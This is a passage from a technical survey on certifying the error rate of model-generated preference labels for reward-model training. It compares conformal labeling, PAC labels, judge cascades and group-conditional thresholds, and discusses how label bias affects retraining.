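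A developer might also want to change the target after seeing the result, for example from 5% to 10% because 5% gave too few labels, but this invalidates the guarantee. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, solve both problems. The ranks of exchangeable scores have a known joint distribution, whatever the model or the data, so it can be simulated. They use the simulations to derive a curve that lies above the actual share of wrong selections at every threshold at once, with a chosen probability such as 90%. The developer can then pick any point on the curve after seeing all of it. Their experiments used simulations and a drug-screening dataset, so we don't yet know how tight the curve would be for preference labels.

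The average error can also meet the target while some kinds of pairs exceed it. On MMLU, the overall error met the 10% target, but the error on machine-learning questions exceeded it. Running the method separately for each subject fixed this, but each subject then needs its own calibration data. For a reward model, code and creative writing would be natural groups to separate.

### PAC labels

The method of Candès and colleagues needs no separate calibration set, because annotators check a random sample from inside the batch.

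1. Choose the largest acceptable share of wrong labels in the finished dataset, ε, and a failure probability. Here they are 10% and 5%.
2. Draw pairs at random from the batch, with replacement, and have annotators label them.
3. For each possible cut-off, mark a sampled pair as an error if the model would label it at that cut-off and its label is wrong. Compute an upper bound on the share of such errors in the *whole batch*.
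4. Loosen the cut-off until the bound first exceeds ε, and use the last cut-off before that.
5. Have annotators label every pair on the uncertain side of the cut-off. Keep the model's labels for the others, except where annotators have already checked them.

Suppose the developer draws 1,000 times from the 10,000 pairs and finds the same errors as in the table. At a confidence cut-off of 0.75, the model would label 680 of the sampled pairs and get 80 wrong. That is 8.0% of all 1,000 draws, with an upper bound of about 9.6%, so the cut-off passes. At 0.70, the observed share is 10.5%, so the method stops.

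The model therefore labels the 6,800 most confident pairs and annotators label the other 3,200. Annotators already checked about 650 of the confident pairs during sampling, so the final dataset has about 3,850 human labels and 6,150 from the model. At $1.30 each, the human labels cost about $5,000, compared with $13,000 if annotators labeled all 10,000 pairs.

The proof resembles the one for fixed-sequence testing. The method can go wrong only if the upper bound is too low at the first cut-off where the true share of errors exceeds ε, which has a probability of at most 5%. Candès and colleagues also let the developer sample some pairs more often than others, such as those with uncertain labels, and weight the results to compensate. This can tighten the bound.

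They tested the method with ε and the failure probability both set to 5%. With GPT-4o as the labeller, it saved 14% of the human labels for the political bias of news articles, 18% for misinformation and 28% for attitudes to global warming in headlines. On ImageNet, with an image classifier, it saved 60%. In all four cases, at least 95% of runs met the error target. Fixed cut-offs gave inconsistent results. Keeping GPT-4o's label whenever its stated uncertainty was below 10% gave 3% errors for political bias but 10% for global warming. A cut-off of 5% nearly eliminated errors on misinformation but saved only 3% of the human labels.

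The savings depend heavily on the model's uncertainty scores. For political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. A small routing model that learned which of the two to trust on each article, and how much, raised the saving to 42%. *HyPAC* (2026) extends this by sending each item to a cheap model, a more expensive reasoning model or a person, and reports larger savings than PAC labels at the same 5% target.

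PAC labels don't always reduce the number of human labels needed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) used them to flag failures in coding sessions, as part of a rule for deciding when testing can stop. The rule needed 3,297 human labels on average with PAC labels and 3,045 with human labels alone. Because the rule had to allow for possible labelling errors, it required about twice as many sessions before testing could stop, which cancelled the benefit of having humans label a smaller share of them.

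### How the procedures compare

The table gives the results for the example batch.

| | Upper confidence bound | Conformal Labeling | PAC labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 10% limits | Selective error rate, in at least 95% of calibration draws | Average share of wrong labels over many runs | Errors in the finished dataset, with 95% probability |
| Human labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 3,850 |
| Model labels kept | 3,500 | 6,000 | 6,150 |
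| Wrong among those | About 6% | About 10% | About 12% |
| Rejected pairs | Left unlabelled | Left unlabelled | Labelled by annotators |

Conformal Labeling can work with the smallest calibration set. If the model gets every calibration pair right, n₀ is zero, the p-values are random numbers, and the method accepts the entire batch as soon as α(n + 1) reaches 1. With a 10% target, that takes nine correct labels, while the upper confidence bound needs 29. Conformal Labeling needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. A developer should be reluctant to label 10,000 pairs based on nine, because a judge that is wrong 30% of the time gets nine in a row right 4% of the time.

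The difference in acceptance rates tends to grow as the model gets weaker. Huang and colleagues' comparison with SGR is a rough guide to its size, since SGR is a more cautious version of the upper-bound procedure. With a 10% target on ImageNet, Conformal Labeling accepted 73% of the labels from a classifier that was wrong 23% of the time, and SGR accepted 66%. For a classifier that was wrong 40% of the time, the figures were 30% and 15%.

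PAC labels behave quite differently with a weak model, because the error target covers the whole batch and correct human labels offset wrong model labels. With ε at 10% and 1,000 draws, PAC labels would still let the judge that is wrong 30% of the time regardless of its confidence label about 2,800 of the 10,000 pairs, and 30% of those labels would be wrong. In an informal test by Huang and colleagues with a 5% target for total error, 7% of Qwen3-32B's labels on MMLU were wrong, as were 13% of a weak image classifier's labels.

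For a single self-training batch, the upper confidence bound seems the best default, because it proves the high-probability limit and 1,000 human labels are affordable. Conformal Labeling is worth considering when the model is too weak for the stricter bound to accept many pairs. Both methods leave out the rejected pairs, so the training set over-represents easy comparisons.

### When the target is out of reach

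If the developer lowers the target from 10% to 2%, the upper-bound procedure fails its first test and accepts nothing, because the upper bound at the strictest threshold in the table is 6.2%.

An empty result can mean that the model is too weak or that the calibration set is too small. Even if all 100 calibration pairs above 0.98 had been right, the bound would have been 3.0%, and the test would still have failed. Certifying 2% takes at least 149 accepted pairs with no errors. A developer should do this calculation before paying for any labels, because no model could pass with fewer pairs. If the calibration set is large enough and the procedure still accepts nothing, the remedy is a better model, a better confidence score or a looser target for the next, freshly drawn calibration set.

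Conformal Labeling sometimes still accepts a few labels when the judge can't meet the target. In Gui and colleagues' experiments with OPT-13B, an old language model that answered about half of the questions wrongly, Conformal Labeling accepted almost no answers at a 5% target. A very small accepted batch is therefore a warning sign. The developer can set a minimum size and discard any batch below it without losing the guarantee, because an empty batch counts as zero error, so discarding can't raise the FLR.

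With PAC labels, a stricter target raises the cost of annotation. At an ε of 2%, the cut-off in the example would move to 0.95. The model would label the 2,000 pairs with the highest confidence, and annotators would label the other 8,000. If no cut-off passed, annotators would label all 10,000, and the dataset would still meet its target because none of the labels would come from the model.

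## Results with language-model judges

Several groups have tested these methods on human preferences with a prompted language model in place of a trained reward model. The model receives a question and two responses and outputs the letter of the one it judges better. As in SSRM, the probability of that letter serves as the confidence, so the calibration procedures apply unchanged. On random splits of a single dataset, the procedures usually kept the error close to the target. They accepted anywhere from 2% to nearly all of the labels, depending on the judge and the dataset.

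### Calibration of prompted judges

A judge can agree with annotators fairly often and still be poorly calibrated. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo matched the human choice on 72% of pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of chat instructions, but its letter probabilities had an ECE of 21.7%. Asking it to state its confidence as a number gave almost the same ECE. The errors were mostly overconfidence, and weaker judges had larger errors, with an ECE of 37.4% for Mistral-7B.

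Their remedy, called simulated annotators, works as follows:

1. Write five versions of the prompt. Each one begins with five example comparisons, labelled by a different human annotator.
2. Run the judge on all five and average the probabilities it gives to response A.
3. Choose the response with the higher average, and use that average as the confidence.

If the five prompts give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.25, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.65. Disagreement between the simulated annotators lowers the confidence, much as disagreement between real annotators should.

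The table shows results for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval and on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Confidence score | AlpacaEval ECE | AlpacaEval AUROC | TL;DR ECE | TL;DR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 21.7% | 0.642 | 19.6% | 0.731 |
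| Written confidence | 21.5% | 0.550 | 19.4% | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random example labels | 11.3% | 0.705 | 7.9% | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 10.6% | 0.718 | 6.2% | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individual annotators' labels | 9.5% | 0.723 | 3.9% | 0.755 |

Simulating different people's preferences helps, as Jung and colleagues conclude, but their results with random labels suggest that most of the improvement in calibration comes from averaging over several prompts. With random labels, the expected calibration error (ECE) still fell by 10.4 points on AlpacaEval and 11.7 on TL;DR, compared with 12.2 and 15.7 points with simulated preferences.

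### Trust or Escalate: a cascade of judges

*Trust or Escalate* combines this score with a cascade. Mistral-7B judges each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no label. Jung and colleagues set each judge's threshold separately, applying the upper confidence bound to the calibration pairs that earlier judges left unlabeled. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Giving each judge a third of δ keeps the total chance of failure below δ.

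The best-known result uses a subset of about 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous assistants. Jung and colleagues drew 500 calibration pairs at random, tested on other pairs, and repeated this 1,000 times. GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with the users about 78% of the time and reached 80% agreement in only 14% of the runs. With a target of 80%, the cascade exceeded 80% agreement on average while accepting 79.1% of pairs, and the two cheaper models judged 88% of the accepted pairs.

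At a target of 85% agreement and a δ of 10%, the cascade accepted 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of runs, close to the guaranteed rate of at least 90%. A hand-set threshold of 0.85 on GPT-4-turbo's confidence accepted 95% of pairs but met the target in only one run out of a thousand. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed calibration error met the target in 54% of runs, because a threshold chosen without a confidence bound has no safety margin and misses about half the time.

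The other datasets gave similar success rates. On TL;DR, with a 90% target, the cascade accepted 56% of pairs. Auto-J, a benchmark for judges, was harder because it allows a third label for ties, and GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on only 63% of its pairs. The cascade still met an 80% target in 90% of runs, but accepted only 43% of pairs.

Simulated annotators multiply the number of model calls. At the 85% target on Chatbot Arena, using one prompt instead of five lowered the acceptance rate only from 63% to 61% and cut the API cost by about three quarters. For a large batch of training labels, one prompt looks like the better choice.

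Jung and colleagues also checked which pairs the cascade rejected. They collected three to five new annotations for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On accepted pairs, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 82% on rejected ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in the relative length of the responses or in how many words they shared. The judges therefore seem to abstain on comparisons that people also disagree about.

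### SCOPE: asking in both orders

Prompted judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. For example, a judge might give response A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. *SCOPE* uses a score that reduces this bias by running the judge on both orders.

1. The average is 0.70, so the label is A.
2. The uncertainty is the entropy of that average, −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. The maximum is 0.69, for an average of 0.5.
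3. The method accepts a label if its entropy is below a threshold, which it sets on the calibration pairs with LEC's rule.

If the judge had been run with the responses in only one order, its confidence would have been 0.95. The benefit comes from the second run rather than from using entropy, because entropy depends only on how far the averaged probability is from 0.5. A cut-off on entropy therefore accepts the same labels as a cut-off on that average.

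The experiments used 2,000 pairs without ties from each of RewardBench, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, which covers multi-turn chat. The judges were three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B. In all twelve combinations of judge and dataset, the averaged probability had a lower ECE (6.2% to 17.4%) than the probability from a single order (9.2% to 23.9%).

Written confidence had a lower ECE than the two-order score in seven of the twelve cases, although its AUROC was never above 0.502. Choosing a score by ECE in those seven cases would have meant using one that doesn't separate good labels from bad ones. For Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, written confidence had an ECE of 9.6% and an AUROC of 0.484, while the two-order score had an ECE of 14.5% and an AUROC of 0.744.

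Agreement among five sampled verdicts was also a poor confidence score, ranking labels no better than chance in five of six tests. Huang and colleagues had found it much better than token probabilities in their mathematics tests. The judges here gave only a letter, without any reasoning, so their samples probably repeated one another too often to be informative.

The main experiment randomly split each dataset into 1,000 calibration pairs and 1,000 test pairs, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows average results on MT-Bench with a target error of 10%. The hand-set rule accepts labels with a single-order confidence above 0.9.

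| Judge | Error with no abstention | Error with the hand-set rule | Error with *SCOPE* | Acceptance with *SCOPE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 25.1% | 9.7% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 23.1% | 9.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 20.0% | 9.9% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 18.4% | 9.8% | 54% |

The hand-set rule barely helped, because the judges were more than 90% confident about nearly everything. *SCOPE*'s error was just as close to the target on Chatbot Arena, where it accepted 43% to 58% of the labels, and on RewardBench, where it accepted 59% to 98%. These measurements don't establish the theorem, whose proof contains the same invalid averaging step as LEC's.

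For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, *SCOPE* accepted 2.4 times as many labels as a simpler rule that used single-order confidence and only required the observed calibration error to meet the target. The gain must come from *SCOPE*'s better confidence score and slightly more accurate labels, because the LEC rule it uses to accept labels is stricter than the simpler rule.

With a stricter target of 5%, the acceptance rate on MT-Bench fell to 2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama-3.1-70B. Acceptance rates were also low on hard comparisons. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the 7B and 14B judges were right about 60% of the time. At a 10% target, *SCOPE* accepted 2% of the 7B judge's labels and 11% of the 14B judge's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it accepted 14% and 20%.

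Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to compare responses, is the closest of these judges to a reward model. *SCOPE* accepted 99.6% of Skywork-Critic's labels on RewardBench, where the judge's error was below 10% even before selection, but only 38% on MT-Bench and 40% on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, the error among accepted labels averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits, so it probably exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits.

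*SCOPE* also reports a comparison with *Trust or Escalate* on MT-Bench, in which the older method accepted only 17% to 23% of labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method because it replaces that method's averaged probability with a count of votes from five simulated annotators, which can take only three values. This leaves almost no threshold settings between accepting only unanimous labels and also accepting every label with four votes. The older method also has to meet the stricter high-probability limit.

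Two further tests varied the size of the calibration set and the accuracy of its labels. With Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, the acceptance rate was 36% with 50 calibration pairs, 50% with 200, and 55% with 1,000, so most of the gain came from the first 200 or so labels. Label errors lowered acceptance much more than having fewer labels did. Flipping 5% of the calibration labels at random cut acceptance from 55% to 15%, and flipping 10% cut it to 2%. The true error also fell, to 5.3% and then 2.2%, as the earlier argument about noisy annotations predicts. Annotating 200 pairs carefully looks like a better use of money than annotating 1,000 carelessly.

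### What happens when the data change

Randomly splitting one dataset makes the calibration and test pairs exchangeable. An experiment on such a split tests whether a procedure works when its exchangeability assumption holds and how many labels it accepts, but a developer who labels new data also needs to know what happens when that assumption fails.

Jung and colleagues tested a mild shift between calibration and test data by dividing Chatbot Arena so that the responses in the two sets came from different assistants. At a target of 85% agreement, the cascade accepted 55% of pairs and still met the target in 91% of runs. At a target of 90%, it accepted 32% of pairs and again met the target in 91% of runs.

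The larger change in *SCOPE* had a much worse result. With a threshold calibrated on RewardBench for a target error of 10%, Qwen2.5-32B had an error of 9.8% on other RewardBench pairs, 19.3% on MT-Bench and 20.3% on Chatbot Arena. It accepted about 98% of the labels in all three cases, so the acceptance rate did not show that the error had risen. For the four judges, the error after moving from RewardBench to one of the other datasets was between 15% and 20%. Moving from MT-Bench to RewardBench kept the error below the target, at 3.5% to 5.3%, but many good labels were rejected.

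These results don't conflict. Jung and colleagues divided the assistants at random, so there was no particular reason for the test pairs to be harder, and the questions still came from the same platform. RewardBench, however, is easier for these judges than the other two datasets. Reusing calibration labels from an older assistant, as in the earlier example, probably falls between these two cases.

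Apart from Auto-J, the preference datasets also leave out ties. A real pool of unlabelled pairs contains many near-ties, which nobody can remove before a person has looked at them, so acceptance rates would probably be lower than the published ones. On the other hand, most of the judges are open models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones should rank pairs better. None of the experiments retrained a judge on the labels it had accepted, so they cover only one pass of labelling.

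### Choosing among more than two responses

Developers often sample several responses to a prompt and want to know which one people would like best. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend the method of *Trust or Escalate* to sets of 5, 10 or 20. With more options, the judge's probability spreads over several good responses, and its highest probability becomes a poor guide to whether it is right. Their method has two stages:

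1. In each calibration set of responses, find the rank that the judge gave to the human favourite. Split conformal prediction then gives a number k such that a new favourite is among the judge's top k with probability at least 90%.
2. Keep only the top k, and measure the gap between the scores of the best two. Accept the judge's first choice if the gap exceeds a threshold, set with an upper confidence bound so that at most 10% of choices are wrong when the favourite is on the shortlist.

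The intended guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement among accepted choices. This requires the additional assumption that the shortlist doesn't miss the favourite more often on sets where the gap is large. Li and colleagues found that it missed the favourite less often on those sets. For GPT-OSS-120B on TL;DR with ten responses, the miss rate fell from 7.1% with no threshold to 0.3% with a strict one. This result supports the assumption, but the combined guarantee still depends on it and so is not distribution-free.

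With ten responses, GPT-OSS-120B picked the human favourite 54% to 60% of the time. The two-stage method accepted 64% to 72% of its choices and met the 81% target in at least 95% of splits. A one-stage version with the same kind of score accepted 50% to 58% and met the target in 72% to 79% of splits.

Li and colleagues attribute the one-stage version's failure to confidence no longer rising steadily with accuracy, but fixed-sequence testing doesn't require that. A poor ranking should make the test accept fewer judgments without exceeding the limit. Noise in the test half could explain some of the shortfall, but it can't easily explain why the one-stage version averaged only 74% to 79% agreement for Llama-3-8B with the simplest score. An implementation problem may be responsible, so the size of the two-stage method's advantage is uncertain.

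The data are also partly artificial. The original datasets contain pairs of responses, which Li and colleagues combined into larger sets. When a prompt had too few responses, they generated more with other language models. No person compared the added responses with the one treated as best, so some choices counted as the judge's errors could be better than that response.

### Retrieving evidence before abstaining

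If a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, looking the fact up may be cheaper than asking a person. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), who also developed *SCOPE*, tested this kind of lookup on factual questions in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. The judge decides whether a single answer is true or false. If its uncertainty is above a first threshold, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. The system accepts the second verdict if the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, and otherwise abstains.

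With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a 20% error target, the full system accepted 74% of verdicts on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, compared with 5% from the first run alone. Most of that gain didn't depend on the search results, because acceptance still reached 57% when Badshah and colleagues left them out of the second prompt. Search results mattered more on TriviaQA, where acceptance at a 10% target was 28% from the first run alone, 38% with the second prompt but no search results, and 63% with both. For 14% to 29% of the questions, the search made the judge less certain.

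The theorem behind these numbers covers only thresholds fixed in advance, but Badshah and colleagues chose theirs using the calibration data. They tried every pair, potentially a million combinations with 1,000 questions, and kept the pair that accepted the most. They computed each upper bound as if they had tested only that pair, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The average error still stayed below the target.

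They also report results with a Bonferroni correction for the search over thresholds. The correction cut acceptance from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA with a 10% target, and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA with a 20% target. Bonferroni is far too cautious for so many overlapping thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing over a short list of threshold pairs would also be valid and should reduce acceptance much less.

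In this experiment, another language model decided whether each answer was correct by comparing it with reference answers. The experiment did not involve human preferences, and Badshah and colleagues leave subjective judgements to future work. Retrieval could plausibly help a reward model when two responses disagree about a checkable fact, but it is unlikely to help when they differ in tone.

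## Training on the accepted labels

A certified threshold limits the error rate among accepted labels, but a lower error rate doesn't ensure a better reward model. The wrong labels may nearly all concern one kind of prompt, and a bias that runs through many pairs can do more harm than the same number of scattered mistakes. The accepted pairs may also be too easy for the model to learn much from. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to compare training the same reward model on labels from a certified threshold with training it on labels from a tuned one.

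### How label error enters the loss

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, prove a bound that shows where a certificate could help. They work on simulated robots that learn from recorded data and from comparisons between short stretches of movement. A reward model trained on a few human comparisons labels new pairs and trains on those it is confident about. With high probability,

expected loss ≤ training loss + η × Ω + complexity term + sampling term.

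Here η is the share of wrong pseudo-labels and Ω is the largest possible loss on a single pair. The complexity term grows with the model's flexibility, and the sampling term shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

LEASE assumes the value of η. A certified threshold could replace this assumption with a proven number, but the bound would still be loose. If the model never gives a response a probability below 1%, Ω is −ln(0.01) = 4.6, so a 5% error rate adds as much as 0.23 to the bound. For comparison, a model that always answers 50% has a loss of only 0.69.

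The bound also assumes that the pairs come from the distribution on which the reward model will be evaluated. Selecting pairs changes their distribution, and the theorem has no term for this change. Liu and colleagues do warn, however, that a strict filter could narrow the data and make the reward model less accurate.

### Retraining experiments

Huang and colleagues tested whether labels accepted by Conformal Labeling improve a classifier, but they did not test this on preference data. They generated 27,000 artificial data points in ten classes, trained a classifier on 2,000 labelled points, and used another 2,000 for calibration. They then ran Conformal Labeling with a 10% target on 18,000 unlabelled points, retrained the classifier on the original 2,000 training points plus those with accepted labels, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 5,000.

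| Classifier | Labels accepted | Wrong among them | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 6,142 | 9.72% | 64.92% | 69.60% |
| Small neural network | 5,715 | 8.85% | 65.68% | 68.28% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 4,006 | 9.56% | 59.80% | 60.06% |

All three label sets met the target, but the gains ranged from 0.26 to 4.68 percentage points. XGBoost's gain was the smallest, at 13 of the 5,000 test examples, and could easily be chance.

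The experiment doesn't show that the certificate caused the gains, because it includes no run with a hand-set threshold and none with all 18,000 labels. It also omits the most important comparison on a fixed budget, which is training on the calibration labels as well. The calibration set held 2,000 true labels, as many as the training set, and training on them might have helped as much as training on 6,000 labels of which a tenth were wrong.

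In a separate test on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues compared Conformal Labeling with a hand-set rule that accepted a label when the classifier's confidence was at least 95%. The hand-set rule kept 57% of the correct labels, and 2.8% of the labels it accepted were wrong. Conformal Labeling with a 5% error target kept 72% of the correct labels, and 5.0% of the labels it accepted were wrong. They didn't train a classifier on either set of accepted labels, so we don't know which set would have produced the better one.

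LEASE has training results but no certificate. It accepts a label if the average confidence of three reward models exceeds a cut-off (0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task) and the three roughly agree. On three robot-hand tasks, this filter raised the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 85.4% to 87.4%. The paper's text gives larger improvements than its table. On walking and running tasks, robots trained with the filter scored 5.6% higher on average than robots trained without it. Because the label accuracies and the scores come from different tasks, they don't show how much of the improvement in scores was due to fewer wrong labels.

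A stricter cut-off wasn't always better. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert, raising the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.95 lowered one walking score from 78.4 to 70.6. It raised a pen-handling score from 127.0 to 130.6, though that change is about as large as the variation between runs. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for preference pairs built from a model's own consensus answers. Accuracy was highest, at 85.7%, with a cut-off of 0.5, compared with 82.5% at 0.8 and 83.0% at 0.3.

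Removing the remaining errors may not help much either. *MILES* (2026) describes a system that learns which stored reasoning steps to reuse, using pseudo-labels as its estimate of which past solutions were right. Training only on the truly correct solutions made no statistically detectable difference on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Liang and colleagues found much the same for ConsistRM, where about 9.5% of the labels were wrong. A developer who lowers the target error rate from 10% to 5% may therefore lose many labels and gain little, at least if the errors are scattered.

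### Errors concentrated in one kind of prompt

Suppose 10,000 accepted labels meet a 5% error limit, so at most 500 are wrong. If 1,000 of the labels concern medical questions, all 500 errors could be among them. The error rate would then be 5% overall but 50% on medical questions.

If a group makes up a share p of the accepted labels and the overall error is at most α, the error within the group is at most α/p. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the actions of AI agents and shows that the bound is tight, since it is reached when every error falls in the group. The proof is simple arithmetic and also applies to preference labels.

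They also prove a converse. A method that measures only the overall error must keep it at or below α × p to guarantee α within the group. For a 5% limit in a group with a 10% share, the overall limit must be 0.5%. With the upper confidence bound from the earlier example, certifying 0.5% overall requires at least 598 error-free accepted calibration pairs. Directly certifying 5% within the group requires 59 error-free accepted pairs from that group.

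Label noise in preference data is probably somewhat concentrated on certain prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise depends on the prompt, since people disagree more about complex or ambiguous ones. Noise can also reduce accuracy more for some groups of comparisons than for others. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomised some of the training labels, accuracy held up well on safety comparisons but fell more on reasoning and on RewardBench's Chat Hard category.

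The remedy is to divide the calibration pairs and the batch into groups and compute a separate threshold for each group. The groups must depend only on what the developer knows before seeing the human label, such as the topic, the language, or whether the model chose the longer response.

This requires a lot of calibration labels. If ten groups each looked like the example batch, each would need its own 1,000 labels, for a total of about $13,000 instead of $1,300. A guarantee that holds for all ten groups at once with 95% probability also needs a δ of 0.5% per group, which raises the minimum for a 5% target from 59 to 104 error-free pairs in each group.

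Conformal risk control can work with fewer calibration examples, because it limits only the probability that a label is both accepted and wrong. The lowest target it can guarantee for a group with n calibration examples is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19. Rare categories can have too few examples even for this. The rarest category in Rahman and colleagues' data had at most 22 calibration examples, and its lowest possible target averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They pool categories that are too rare to certify alone, but the guarantee then covers only the pool as a whole, so errors can still concentrate in one category.

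Group thresholds also reduce the number of accepted labels. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested them on multiple-choice questions. They arranged the questions in a tree, with narrow groups, such as one subject at one difficulty level, below broader ones. If a question fails its narrow group's threshold, or that group has no valid threshold, it is checked against the threshold of the broader group.

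With one threshold for everything, the error exceeded the 10% target in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. With the tree, two models had no violations in 500 trials on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of the two answered nothing at all. (The proof has a gap. The method takes the loosest of 100 thresholds that passes, and corrects for the number of groups but not for the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing within each group would fix this.)

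A prompt can also belong to several groups at once, such as code and German. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives exact guarantees for overlapping groups, but only for monotone losses, and selective error is not monotone. Most developers should probably define a few broad groups where mistakes would be serious and accept that the rest have only a limit on average error.

### What the filter leaves out

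A confidence filter keeps the pairs from which the current model learns least. For each pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model assigns to the label. If the model is 95% confident in its own label, that magnitude is 0.05. If the model is 55% confident and a human labels the pair, it is 0.45 when the annotator agrees with the model and 0.55 when they disagree, about ten times as large.

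This argument is weaker for systems that restart training each round. Xu and colleagues, for instance, reinitialise PerSPL's reward model before each new round. A fresh model does learn from easy pairs, but the previous model had already learned much of the same information.

Some developers do the opposite and filter out pairs that a model already labels correctly with confidence. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) keeps a pair only if a baseline model's probability differs from the label by more than 0.2. When the label is not a tie, this keeps pairs where the baseline gives the labelled response a probability below 0.8. These include every pair that SSRM's cut-off would reject as too uncertain, as well as pairs where the baseline confidently prefers the wrong response. The method can use these pairs because they come with target labels, whereas a model that labels its own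 data has no reliable labels for the pairs it finds hard.

LEASE offers some evidence that narrow data limits the gains from self-training. For a hopping robot with one learning algorithm, training on 100 labelled comparisons gave a score of 56.0 without self-training and 55.9 with it, while training on 2,000 labelled comparisons gave 94.3. For a running robot, the scores in the same order were 59.1, 60.2 and 91.0. Liu and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the narrow range of behaviour in the recorded data, which also limited the variety of the generated pairs. They didn't test this explanation separately, and on most other tasks self-training came much closer to the result with 2,000 labels.

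Some evidence also favors dropping hard pairs. In simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that reward models trained on clear preferences led to better choices than models trained on ambiguous or inconsistent ones, and it suggests filtering out ambiguous samples. But the simulations varied the amount of label noise, so they support cleaning the labels of close pairs more than removing those pairs.

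A developer can recover some of the hard pairs without new annotation. In the example batch, 650 of the 1,000 calibration pairs, which annotators had already labelled, fell below the 0.90 threshold. Once the threshold is fixed and the batch is labelled, the developer can add those 650 pairs to the training set, but can't then use them to calibrate the retrained model.

### Errors that many pairs share

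Randomly flipped labels pull a response's share of wins towards 50%, but the response people prefer still wins most of its comparisons as long as fewer than half the labels flip. With enough data, the model still learns the right order, but with less confidence.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, after randomly swapping some of the labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model's preferred response changed on 11% of pairs. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information, and the model ranked responses by length.

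Now suppose all 500 wrong labels among the 10,000 occur because the model favours long responses. The shorter response is better in 800 of the accepted pairs, and the 500 mistakes are all among them. The longer response is then labelled as better in 62.5% of those pairs, and the retrained model learns to prefer it. The 62.5% is the α/p result again (5% divided by 8%), for a group that the developer may never have thought to define.

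*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about annotators whose shared working conditions sway their judgements. If a bias moves the preference on a pair from 50% to 53%, a model that fits the labels exactly shifts its score difference by 0.12 in the direction of the bias. More labels with the same bias only make the model learn the shift more precisely.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, systematic shifts in graded preference labels lowered accuracy less than randomising half the labels did. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% without noise, between 80.8% and 84.6% with systematic shifts, and 75.7% with half the labels randomised. These results probably don't apply to a length bias, because it changes which response is preferred, whereas a rater who exaggerates every preference by one grade still mostly prefers the same response.

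Filtering by confidence doesn't help much against errors that judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a filter based on disagreement between judges can remove difficult cases and keep those where all the judges are confidently wrong. It concludes that selective evaluation needs either an outside signal of error or a model that links disagreement to shared mistakes. A human-labelled calibration set provides an outside signal if the annotators don't share the judges' bias. Confident mistakes in that set count like any others, so the limit on label error still holds.

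The limit doesn't remove those mistakes, though. If the model is most confident in the biased labels, a stricter threshold discards correct labels and keeps the biased ones. Separate thresholds for pairs where the model chose the longer response and pairs where it chose the shorter one would at least prevent a low average error rate from masking a high error rate in the first group.

### Weighting pairs instead of discarding them

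Giving doubtful pairs less weight would keep more of the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, use conformal prediction to choose the weights. A language model generates answers to each prompt, and another model picks the better of two. The method then works as follows:

1. Using 100 calibration examples, build two conformal sets of answers, one with 80% coverage and one with 50%. An answer enters a set if its uncertainty score is low enough.
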